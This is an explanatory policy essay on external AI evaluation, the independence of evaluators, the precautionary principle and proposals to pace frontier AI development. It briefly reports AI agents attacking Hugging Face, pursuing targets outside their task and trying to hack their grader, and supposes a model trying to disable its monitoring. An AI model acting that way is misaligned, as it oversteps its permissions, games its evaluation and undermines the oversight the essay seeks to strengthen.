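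OpenAI's Sam Altman promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that the company had chosen Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms are considerably narrower than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not "employee-like".

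Transluce's staff will spend six weeks studying how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour. They take no fee, but OpenAI covers the computing costs, approves each team member, decides on every request for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish a list of the requests OpenAI refused. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

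Apollo's team of six will work at OpenAI for four months under a different restriction. It cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer at Larkspur told Apollo that managers had ignored a warning about Heron, Larkspur could decline to confirm this. Unless Apollo found other proof, it could then publish only that Larkspur had declined.

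Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two groups seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. It expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time, and they can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance. No law required OpenAI to let anyone in, and four capable teams with limited access are better than none. But the Forum had published its conditions two months earlier, so OpenAI had those to work from.

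### Access at the company's discretion

A finding is weaker when the company controls what evaluators see, even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose Larkspur carried out 50 training runs while building Heron, and in two of them the model tried to switch off its monitoring. An evaluator has time to read the logs of only ten runs. If she picks them at random, she has about a 36% chance of finding at least one of the two bad runs. If she could read 30, the chance would rise to about 84%. Because she chose at random, she can publish these odds, and readers can decide how much a clean result should reassure them.

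If Larkspur picks the ten runs, nobody can calculate the odds. Larkspur may have chosen fairly, or it may have sent the tidiest logs because they were easiest to read. Either way, the clean result depends on Larkspur's judgement, which the evaluator was supposed to check.

A company's power to withdraw access also affects what evaluators choose to publish. An evaluator who wants to examine Heron's successor has a reason to soften her criticism of Heron. In a Council on Foreign Relations article on the planned American regulator, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy describe current access as granted release by release and subject to non-disclosure agreements. Without guaranteed access, they write, an oversight body is "free to evaluate only what it is allowed to see".

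Evaluators also often get very little time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators often have limited access to models and limited information about them, which makes their tests less rigorous. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term, so Larkspur and its evaluator could reasonably disagree about whether ten logs were enough.

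Testing only the finished model can miss dangers that appear earlier. In 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells its services as an evaluator and would benefit from a wider role, but its argument is right, because an evaluator who arrives a week before release cannot observe what a model did before then.

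Developers do have legitimate secrets. Anthropic said it redacted METR's report to remove information that could speed up other developers, and a safety assessment should not publish instructions for faster AI research. But the company also decides which information falls into that category. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's AI safety institute, recommends maximum transparency as the default. A government agency could hold Larkspur to that standard by receiving the full report and ruling on each redaction, which would give outsiders a reason to believe that the redactions cover only trade secrets.

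### The trouble with credit ratings

The credit-rating industry is the closest precedent for evaluators who depend on developers' fees. Investors paid rating agencies until about 1970, but now the agencies are paid by the borrowers whose bonds they rate.

Moody's started charging borrowers instead of investors in 1970, but Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until 1974. A 2012 study by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged borrowers, S&P's ratings were lower on average. Once S&P charged borrowers too, its ratings rose to match. The study could not show which agency's ratings had been more accurate, but it is good evidence that who paid for the ratings affected them.

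The damage was far worse for complicated mortgage securities, because a few banks supplied most of the rating business. The official American inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The collapse in house prices and bad statistical models explain much of this, so fees were not the only cause. But AI evaluation would have even fewer customers than mortgage ratings did, and its statistical methods are newer.

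In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to rate these securities, so that banks could not choose the agencies themselves. The final law ordered a study instead, and the SEC never adopted the plan.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy want to prevent the same problem in AI by keeping three jobs separate in both organisation and funding. The first is writing the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", which AI companies should not fund. The second is building shared testing tools, which the industry could pay for through an engineering body such as MLCommons. The third would be carrying out the evaluations.

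This is a good division because a developer that pays for the specifications could influence every later result, while one that pays for tools everybody uses is less able to favour itself. The tools still need oversight. For instance, if the shared software could run only four-hour hacking trials, no evaluator would learn what an amateur could do with Heron in 40 hours. Public money would be a better source of funding for the specifications than donations, since donors may hold shares in AI companies, as Bak-Coleman points out.

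The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which their own association, the Frontier Model Forum, would help start. A common fund would stop a developer such as Larkspur from withholding its own evaluator's fee. But if the association also decided who received the money, developers could still deny funding to an evaluator they all disliked.

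### Random assignment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit comes from industrial pollution in India. From the 1990s, the state of Gujarat required many factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*.

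The experiment covered 473 factories for two years. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for new rules, and the others carried on as before. In the treatment group:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Engineers returned to a random 20% of the sites or measurements soon afterwards and took the readings again.
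- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

The old system produced false readings. Auditors reported that about 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the researchers' own measurements showed that about 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the result did not depend on finding more honest auditors. The factories also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the biggest reductions came from the worst polluters. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

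The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without central payment and repeat checks. A government that copied only random assignment might get much weaker results. But all three measures together would be easy to describe in an AI law. Anthropic's framework already suggests assigning some evaluators at random. A public agency could also pay them from a levy on developers and hire a second team to repeat part of the work.

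The random draw is the hardest part to copy, because few people are qualified. Suppose six organisations could test Heron properly. Larkspur funds two of them, a competitor owns part of another, and the head of a fourth left Larkspur last year. A strict conflict-of-interest rule would leave only two for the draw. Larkspur could easily keep on good terms with both, and each would know it had an even chance of getting the next job. By contrast, an auditor in Gujarat who annoyed one factory had hundreds of other possible customers.

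Excluding everyone who has ever worked for a developer would be a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues note that expertise is now concentrated in private companies, and an evaluator who has never seen a large training run may not know what to ask for. A better rule would apply first to individuals, then to whole organisations. Someone who left Larkspur within the last four years could help test other companies' models, and could advise on Heron but not sign the verdict. Anyone negotiating for a job with Larkspur would leave the Heron team at once. After the evaluation, team members would have to wait a year before joining Larkspur, and the central fund could compensate them for the delay. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors already include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods.

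Two other parts of the Gujarat package, auditor access and repeat checks, need legal backing. A factory could not choose which chimney the auditor measured, but Larkspur can choose what its auditors see unless a law guarantees them access. Repeat checks need the same guarantee because a second team that sees only the logs Larkspur chose for the first will repeat the first team's mistakes.

Gujarat's auditors compared the dust in a chimney with the legal limit, and another engineer could repeat the reading a few days later. Evaluators of frontier AI have no equally settled measure of danger, and no payment scheme can supply one. Two honest, well-paid teams with full access could run reasonable tests on Heron and disagree about whether it is safe to release.

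## The precautionary principle

When two honest teams disagree about Heron, whoever decides on the release must still choose between releasing it and waiting. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for such cases. They share the idea that a lack of scientific certainty does not by itself justify inaction against a serious threat.

West German officials developed the precautionary principle in the 1970s, when they faced acid rain and a polluted North Sea. It appealed partly because of earlier failures, such as when regulators waited for proof that asbestos caused lung disease. By the time they had it, many people had breathed in the fibres. Lawyers and governments later extended the principle from the environment to public health and dangerous technologies, as *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes in a discussion of AI.

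### The weak and strong versions

The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under this principle, when there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, governments may not put off cost-effective measures against the damage just because the science is still uncertain.

This principle rules out one bad argument but does not determine what anyone should do. If a similar rule covered AI, Larkspur could not object to a proposed test on the grounds that nobody has proved Heron will be used to attack a hospital, but it could still object that the test costs too much for the protection it gives.

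In January 1998, 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists met at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin and agreed on a stronger version of the principle. One of the organisers, the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), published the text in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The text calls for precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established". It also puts the burden of proof on the "proponent of an activity, rather than the public", so Larkspur would lose if the evidence about Heron were inconclusive.

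In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) quotes an even stricter version from Brent Blackwelder, then president of Friends of the Earth. The philosopher Neil Manson showed that every version has the same three parts, which makes the versions easier to compare.

| | Harm that triggers it | Evidence required | Action it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Do not use uncertainty to delay cost-effective measures |
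| Wingspread | Any threat to health or the environment | Some causal links may be unproven | Take precautions; the proponent bears the burden of proof |
| Blackwelder | Significant damage to health or the environment | Uncertainty about the damage or its likelihood | Stop the activity until science shows the damage will not occur |

Of two people who agree that Heron calls for precaution, one might want to warn hospitals after a single worrying trial, while the other might want a ban, but only after several such trials. A version of the precautionary principle that leaves out any of its three parts gives an official very little to apply.

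Wingspread doesn't specify how much the proponent must prove. Blackwelder's wording requires something close to certainty, which no developer could supply for a general-purpose model. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, most defenders of a reversed burden would require the proponent to show safety only up to a set threshold. Even this milder burden affects what people learn. It gives Larkspur a reason to pay for trials to show that Heron is safe enough, whereas Larkspur may prefer not to investigate if the public must show that Heron is dangerous.

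### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein thinks the weak versions of the principle are true but nearly trivial, because no sensible government demands certainty before it acts. He concedes that they are useful against people who do, and mentions a poll in which almost a fifth of Americans opposed any costly step on global warming until "we are sure" that it is a problem.

He criticizes the strong principle, which he takes to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He objects that this principle "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". Long trials, for example, protect patients from bad drugs, but they also keep good drugs from patients who may die without them. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. In the early 2000s, American officials were considering a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking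 water, which would cost over $200 million and save between five and about a hundred lives a year. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the expense would close some local water systems and leave people drinking from private wells with even more arsenic.

Heron has the same problem. A criminal could use it to break into a hospital, but the hospital's staff could use it to find and repair the weak points first. If the government blocks it, patients may die in an attack that Heron would have helped prevent. An official who must avoid every possible risk to patients can neither release Heron nor block it.

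Sunstein attributes the principle's popularity partly to psychology. People feel losses more strongly than missed gains, and they worry more about new dangers than familiar ones. So they notice the attack Heron might enable and overlook the one it might stop. This is a fair warning, but similar biases can favour release. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, points out that people who expect to profit from AI now may give too little weight to harms that seem distant and hypothetical.

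Defenders of the principle answer that Sunstein has picked an unusually crude version. Most versions require a serious threat, and the danger of acting is often much smaller than the danger of doing nothing. The philosopher Daniel Steel reviewed alleged cases of excessive precaution and found that governments had often not regulated at all. When they had, their measures were usually mild and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing the sweetener saccharin.

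Steel's history is good evidence that regulators tend to act too late, at least on pollution and chemicals. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a ban on a very capable model could have far greater downsides than a label on a sweetener. Officials also can't tell from this tendency to delay which precaution to take.

### Choosing the least bad worst case

One way to make the principle precise is a rule called maximin. A decision-maker who follows it compares options only by their worst possible outcomes and picks the one whose worst outcome is least bad.

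Maximin is often a poor rule. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. It would do so even if the 15 were almost certain.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, argued that maximin is reasonable when four conditions hold:

- Nobody can estimate the probabilities, or the estimates are extremely unreliable.
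- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- Those outcomes are realistic. A far-fetched story is not enough.

Hopster, a philosopher who writes on climate uncertainty, finds that all scholars working on the principle seem to agree on the last condition, that the threat has to be a realistic possibility. Without this condition, anyone could stop a project by imagining something terrible.

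Heron probably doesn't meet Gardiner's conditions. Blocking it could also lead to a fatal attack on a hospital, so the cautious option guarantees very little. The conditions fit Heron's sister model better, if it could realistically help an amateur start a pandemic. The worst result of banning that model might be slower medical research, which is bad but survivable. Even here, people would argue about the second condition, because someone with an incurable disease may care a great deal about faster research.

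Gardiner's version of the rule is much narrower. It doesn't apply when every option has an unacceptable worst case, so it avoids the paralysis Sunstein describes. Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, observe that writers increasingly defend a principle limited to catastrophes, and Sunstein later proposed one.

Another philosopher, Greg Bognar, objects that maximin is unnecessary. If nobody knows the probabilities, one can treat every outcome as equally likely and calculate the average result, which gives the same answer in Gardiner's cases. But the calculation depends on how someone lists the outcomes. The chance of disaster is 50% if the list is "disaster" and "no disaster", but 67% if it is "hospital attack", "power-grid attack" and "neither", even though nobody has learned anything new about Heron.

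### Steel's test of consistency

Steel deals with Sunstein's objection more directly. He keeps the Rio Declaration's idea that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction against serious threats, but requires any version of the principle to be proportionate, meaning consistent and efficient. Consistency means that the version used to justify a precaution must not also give grounds for rejecting it. Efficiency means choosing the cheapest precaution that passes this test.

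The rule "do nothing that might lead to a fatal attack on a hospital" counts against both releasing Heron and blocking it, so it fails the consistency test and officials should discard it. Steel would have them first choose a safety target, then look for the least demanding standard of evidence that gives consistent advice.

Suppose the officials now require evidence from a realistic trial, such as the one in which two volunteers got into the copied hospital network with Heron's help. If no comparable trial shows that hospitals are in danger without Heron, the rule supports holding the model back but not releasing it. If repairing the failed safeguard would meet the target as well as a permanent ban would, they should order the repair on grounds of efficiency.

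This answers the charge of incoherence, but the officials still have to choose the target and the standard of evidence. A demanding standard could also lead them to miss a real danger. There may be no trial of what happens to hospitals that can't use Heron, perhaps because nobody had a reason to pay for one.

By this point Sunstein and Steel hold fairly similar views. Sunstein praises the European Commission's 2000 guidelines, under which measures should be proportionate and their costs and benefits compared. He also suggests matching the response to the evidence, with more research when evidence is weak, public disclosure when it is somewhat stronger, and controls when it is stronger still. Steel would add that ordinary cost-benefit analysis needs probabilities. Without them, officials tend to stall or use numbers that nobody has good reason to believe.

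### Wrongly blocking and wrongly allowing

Industry groups in Europe have promoted a rival "innovation principle" since 2013. In its weak form, officials should count what society loses when a rule stops or slows a new technology. In its strong form, people may release a new technology unless someone makes a compelling case that it will cause serious harm, which is nearly the reverse of Blackwelder's version.

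Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible because both concern the consequences of a mistake. An official can err by blocking a safe model or by allowing a dangerous one. A sensible official weighs the consequences of both errors and asks how strong the evidence must be before blocking is the better choice.

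Whether to block a model depends on how many times more likely the evidence is if the model is dangerous than if it is safe. To justify blocking, this ratio must exceed the odds, before seeing the evidence, that the model is safe, multiplied by the harm of wrongly blocking it and divided by the harm of wrongly allowing it.

Suppose Heron would bring benefits worth $100 million, but would also cause a loss of $10 billion if it has a certain hidden fault. Wrongly blocking it costs $100 million, while wrongly allowing it costs $9.9 billion, because the faulty model still brings its benefits. The first cost is 1/99 of the second.

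- If the chance of a fault is 0.1%, the odds of safety are 999 to 1. The official should block Heron only on evidence about ten times likelier to come from a faulty model.
- If the chance is 1%, the odds are 99 to 1, and any evidence that leans towards a fault is enough.
- If the chance is 10%, the official should block Heron unless the evidence is at least 11 times likelier to come from a safe model.

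Sometimes the costs or the odds are so lopsided that no available evidence could change the answer. The official should then block or release at once, depending on which the costs or odds favour. A supporter of weak precaution would want the immediate block, and a supporter of the weak innovation principle would want the immediate release. Kaivanto recommends a policy of "wait-and-monitor" for cases in between. The same official can therefore follow both principles without contradiction.

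The strong forms of the two views conflict. One holds that no benefit could ever justify a risk to human life, and the other that nothing could justify holding back progress. Each treats a different kind of mistake as infinitely bad, so no evidence about Heron could bring their supporters to agree.

Kaivanto acknowledges that the argument has a large weakness when applied to frontier AI. A general-purpose model has so many uses that nobody can credibly list the losses a wrong decision could cause. Kaivanto therefore thinks such models are ill-suited to regulatory sandboxes, which are limited trials supervised by a regulator. The same difficulty affects any calculation about a real frontier model, so the figures for Heron can show how the reasoning works but not what a real agency should conclude.

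### Release, test or block

Officials can also pay for a test to learn more. In millions of dollars, the benefit *B* is still 100, the loss *L* is still 10,000, and the test costs *c* = 5. The chance of a fault is *p*. If there is a fault, the test catches it with probability *d* = 0.5. The test never raises a false alarm, and Larkspur does not release a model that fails.

Immediate release is worth 100 − 10,000*p* on average, and blocking is worth nothing. To see what the test is worth, compare it with immediate release. Half the time that Heron has the fault, the test prevents a net loss of *L* − *B*, or 9,900. So testing beats immediate release when

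*p* × *d* × (*L* − *B*) > *c*.

With these figures, that means 4,950*p* > 5, so testing is better once *p* exceeds about 0.1%. The total value of testing is 95 − 5,050*p*, which falls below zero when *p* exceeds about 1.9%. Above that, it is better to block Heron without testing it.

| Chance of a fault | Release now | Test first | Block | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 95 | 92.5 | 0 | Release |
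| 0.5% | 50 | 69.8 | 0 | Test |
| 1.5% | −50 | 19.3 | 0 | Test |
| 3% | −200 | −56.5 | 0 | Block |

If Heron has a 3% chance of being faulty, the $5 million test is not worth running, even though the danger is greatest in this case. A model that passes would still have about a 1.5% chance of being faulty, and without further tests, release is only worthwhile below 1%. Heron would therefore stay off the market whatever the result.

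A better test changes this a lot. If it caught 90% of faults, testing would be worthwhile until *p* reached about 8.7%. Developers who want to sell powerful models therefore have good reason to want better tests, since an honest official with only a weak test has little choice but to block them. False alarms make testing less worthwhile. If one safe model in ten failed, *p* would have to exceed about 0.3% before the test was worth running.

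The answer also depends heavily on *L*. If the possible loss were a hundred times larger, both thresholds would fall to about a hundredth, and the official should block Heron at only a 0.02% chance. Few people can tell a 0.02% chance from a 0.002% chance, so for the very worst outcomes the calculation requires more precision than anyone has.

### When experts cannot agree on the probability

Suppose three qualified experts study Heron and put the chance of a fault at 0.05%, 0.5% and 3%. The first would recommend releasing it, the second testing it and the third blocking it, even if all three agreed on how bad an attack would be.

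The official could average the estimates, which gives about 1.2% and favours testing. But most of that average comes from the most worried expert's estimate. Whoever picks the experts could therefore change the decision from testing to blocking by replacing that expert with one who said 10%, which would raise the average to about 3.5%.

The official could also be deliberately cautious. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons. Someone may be pessimistic because nobody can give precise probabilities, or may care more about bad outcomes even when the probabilities are known. Disagreement among experts supports only the first reason.

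*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Rush Stewart, 2025) lists some of the main rules for making cautious decisions, which can give different answers. A rule called gamma-maximin judges each option by its average result under the least favourable estimate, which in effect gives the most worried expert a veto. At 3%, blocking is worth 0, testing −56.5 and immediate release −200, so the official blocks Heron.

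Minimax regret compares each option with what would have been best if a given expert were right. If the 0.05% estimate is correct, blocking Heron is 95 worse than the best option. If the 3% estimate is correct, testing is 56.5 worse than blocking, and immediate release is 200 worse. Testing has the smallest maximum regret, so the official chooses to test Heron. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer this rule because it gives some weight to lost benefits. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case.

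Decision-makers should look for a better option before choosing between these rules. Suppose Larkspur could give Heron only to vetted hospital security teams, with a benefit of 30 and a possible loss of 500. This limited release is worth 15 even if the most worried expert is right, so gamma-maximin now favours it over blocking. Its largest regret is about 65, against 71.5 for testing, so minimax regret favours it too. The experts no longer need to settle their disagreement about *p* before a decision is made.

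*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) uses a mathematical model to support a similar approach, in which the regulator caps the use of a new technology and raises or lowers the cap as it becomes more or less confident about safety. For Heron, the cap would work only if the model stayed with the vetted teams. If a criminal stole it, the possible loss would go back to 10,000.

A limited release also keeps the official's options open. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that a reversible choice has extra value when people expect to learn more later. If the government holds Heron back today, it can still release it next month, but it may not be able to undo a release. This favours waiting only if someone uses the time to learn more, because after six months with no new tests the three experts would be no better informed.

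People who don't trust the tests will be harder to satisfy. They will treat a test that officials say catches half of all faults as if it caught none. Their only options are then to release if their estimate is below 1% and block if it is above, so someone who believes 0.9% will demand the opposite of someone who believes 1.1%. Kaivanto predicts this kind of polarisation when the public stops trusting science, which is a practical reason to care whether evaluators are independent.

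### Who may choose the number

Larkspur should supply evidence about *p*, but it should not have the final say, because even an honest estimate would lead it to the wrong decision. Suppose the company keeps 60 of the 100 in benefits and would go bankrupt after paying 500 in damages. Its expected profit from releasing Heron is 60 − 500*p*, so it would gain from release whenever *p* is below 12%. For everyone together, releasing it without a test stops being worthwhile when *p* reaches 1%.

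Independent experts are the right people to estimate *p*, because it depends on how Heron behaves. They should report what they believe, with a range and their reasons, and leave the decision about how cautious to be to someone who can defend it in public. Some philosophers think that experts who advise regulators should lean towards false alarms, because missing a real danger is worse than investigating an imaginary one. That worry is reasonable, but if an expert believes the chance is 1.2% and reports 2.4% to be safe, the recommendation changes from testing to blocking, and the official doesn't know why. The official may then add caution a second time.

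Public officials should decide how much caution to apply because they have the mandate to accept risks for other people. But they shouldn't be able to choose whichever estimate suits them. Sunstein notes that European farmers invoked precaution against American competitors who were more likely to grow genetically modified crops. An official who wanted to hurt Larkspur could quote the 3% estimate, then the 0.05% estimate when a friendlier company submitted a similar model. A legislature could make this harder by setting the rules for choosing experts and handling their disagreements before either company applied.

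Under the Wingspread text, the process must also be "open, informed and democratic" and include the people who could be affected. Hospital patients can say how bad it would be to lose their hospital for a week and whether they would feel safer with or without Heron on the market, though they can't estimate *p* better than an evaluator can.

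## Precaution in AI policy

Even officials who agree on how cautious to be will often find the evidence about a model inconclusive. Whether the model is released then depends on the rule's default. Suppose evaluators study ten models and conclude that three are clearly safe, one is clearly dangerous, and six could be either. Three models reach the public if developers must show that a model is safe before releasing it, and nine do if developers may release a model unless the government shows that it is dangerous.

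The default also gives one side a reason to stall. Suppose Heron is among the uncertain six, a three-month trial would settle the matter, and sales would bring Larkspur $20 million a month. If Heron needs approval first, Larkspur loses $60 million while it waits, so it will hand over its logs quickly and may offer to pay for the trial. But the agency loses nothing by being slow, and an unfriendly official can cost Larkspur another $20 million by asking for one more month. If Larkspur may sell Heron during the trial, it earns the $60 million and profits from each week it delays answering the agency's questions.

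A lower standard of proof can make a strict default less restrictive. If developers only had to show that a model was probably safe, four of the six uncertain models might pass, and the two rules would give different results for only two models instead of six.

### Proving that a model is safe

Among the current proposals in Congress, the MONITOR Act's licensing system puts the heaviest burden on developers. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) describes a related scheme in which a company would have to convince outside auditors that its model will not cause harm or escape human control. If it failed to convince them, it would have to halt development until it had dealt with their concerns.

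Westover wants AI development to slow down a great deal but opposes using safety audits to do it. Nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on their own judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and Westover expects companies to carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

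A reversed burden of proof may protect the public less than it appears to. Larkspur's result would depend mostly on how strict its auditors were, since strict auditors would approve no very capable model and lenient ones would approve nearly all of them. Checks on releases would also not stop a thief from copying an unreleased model from a badly secured computer. Westover compares the scheme to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that may work less well than the driver expects.

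### The employees' letter and Amodei's essays

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI builds better AI (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). They worked at companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Willison (2026) later gave the total as 1,324. Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed.

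*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories asked for the means to slow down if that ever became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. This probably helped people at rival companies to agree, but it left open who would decide when to do so. OpenAI endorsed the effort in similar terms, saying in a statement reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz) that the world might "at some point in the future" need to pace AI.

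People who want their own employer to slow down may still need the government's help, because the companies face what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would each be worth $8 billion if both slowed down and $5 billion if both raced. If only one raced, it would be worth $10 billion and the other $2 billion. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worth $5 billion, although both would prefer $8 billion. A law that binds both companies would solve the problem. So would an agreement that let each check the other's compliance, which a September letter on the New York State Assembly (2026) website asks the laboratories to negotiate. But competition law may limit what rivals can agree.

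In September, Amodei (2026) made a broader argument for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, because AI had started to speed up the building of its own successors and because OpenAI's agents, in the attack on Hugging Face, had gone after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not learn much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of that time. But he argued that an extra year or two spent on safety research now could greatly reduce the risk.

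Amodei's plan had three steps: evaluators inside the companies, common limits among developers in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) added principles for legislation but still rejected a pause. The main new idea is a waiting period, which Lifland (2026) quotes in detail in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

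Under this rule, nobody has to prove that the model is safe or dangerous. The developer has to wait, but the agency cannot extend the wait by failing to answer. Larkspur could sell Heron during the wait, if other rules allowed it, as long as its researchers did not use Heron to build the next model.

As an experiment, Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the measure instead of the recommended 60 to 90 days, and it postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to at least January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) links the shorter period to investors' pressure for new models. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had already compared the September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick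 fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he thought he should have said the car slowed to 85 rather than 50.

Even the full waiting period might not delay advanced AI by much. Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used a model from Lifland's research group, the AI Futures Project, and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

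Both estimates come from the same forecasting tool and simulate something that has never happened, so the exact numbers of days mean little. But they fall well short of the year or two that Amodei said would make a large difference, so his case depends on the agency lengthening the wait or on his other measures. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, prefer to limit the share of computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap, with audited accounts of how companies use their computers, would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by about a year.

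Amodei would instead block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Amodei thinks this rewards companies for making models safer, while a cap only slows them down. Amodei's approach brings back Westover's problem, because someone must judge whether the safety improvements are good enough.

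In an essay published the same day as Amodei's, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also want limits on capability that rise only as safeguards are shown to work, but Parekh points out that they name no government role or enforcement. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that part of the difficulty is that people who favour pacing have not agreed on what it would involve.

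### Safeguards chosen by companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy that lists capability thresholds, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon. When a model crosses a threshold, the policy calls for stronger safeguards.

A developer's own safety policy can be quite precautionary. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added safeguards because its tests could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for helping with weapons of mass destruction. But a company can also loosen its own rules. OpenAI's 2025 policy allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, which is when commercial pressure on OpenAI would be strongest.

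California's approach relies more on disclosure. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter AI safety bill and asked a group of experts for advice. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a policy of "trust but verify". Developers would publish information about their models and safety practices, outside evaluators would check it, and the law would protect whistleblowers. Officials would use reports of harm after release to see where the rules needed to change. The experts did not endorse any particular bill, but later in 2025 California passed a law requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

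Under this approach, Larkspur could release Heron while officials were still learning about it. But Bommasani and colleagues do not want officials to wait until people are harmed. They count simulations, deliberate attempts to break a model, and the history of other technologies as evidence. They also accept that some harms from AI could be irreversible, and correcting the rules after an accident may be too late for those.

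Correction also depends on officials hearing about accidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office as well as to the public. It also mentions recent assessments that US state laws may be ill-equipped for such events.

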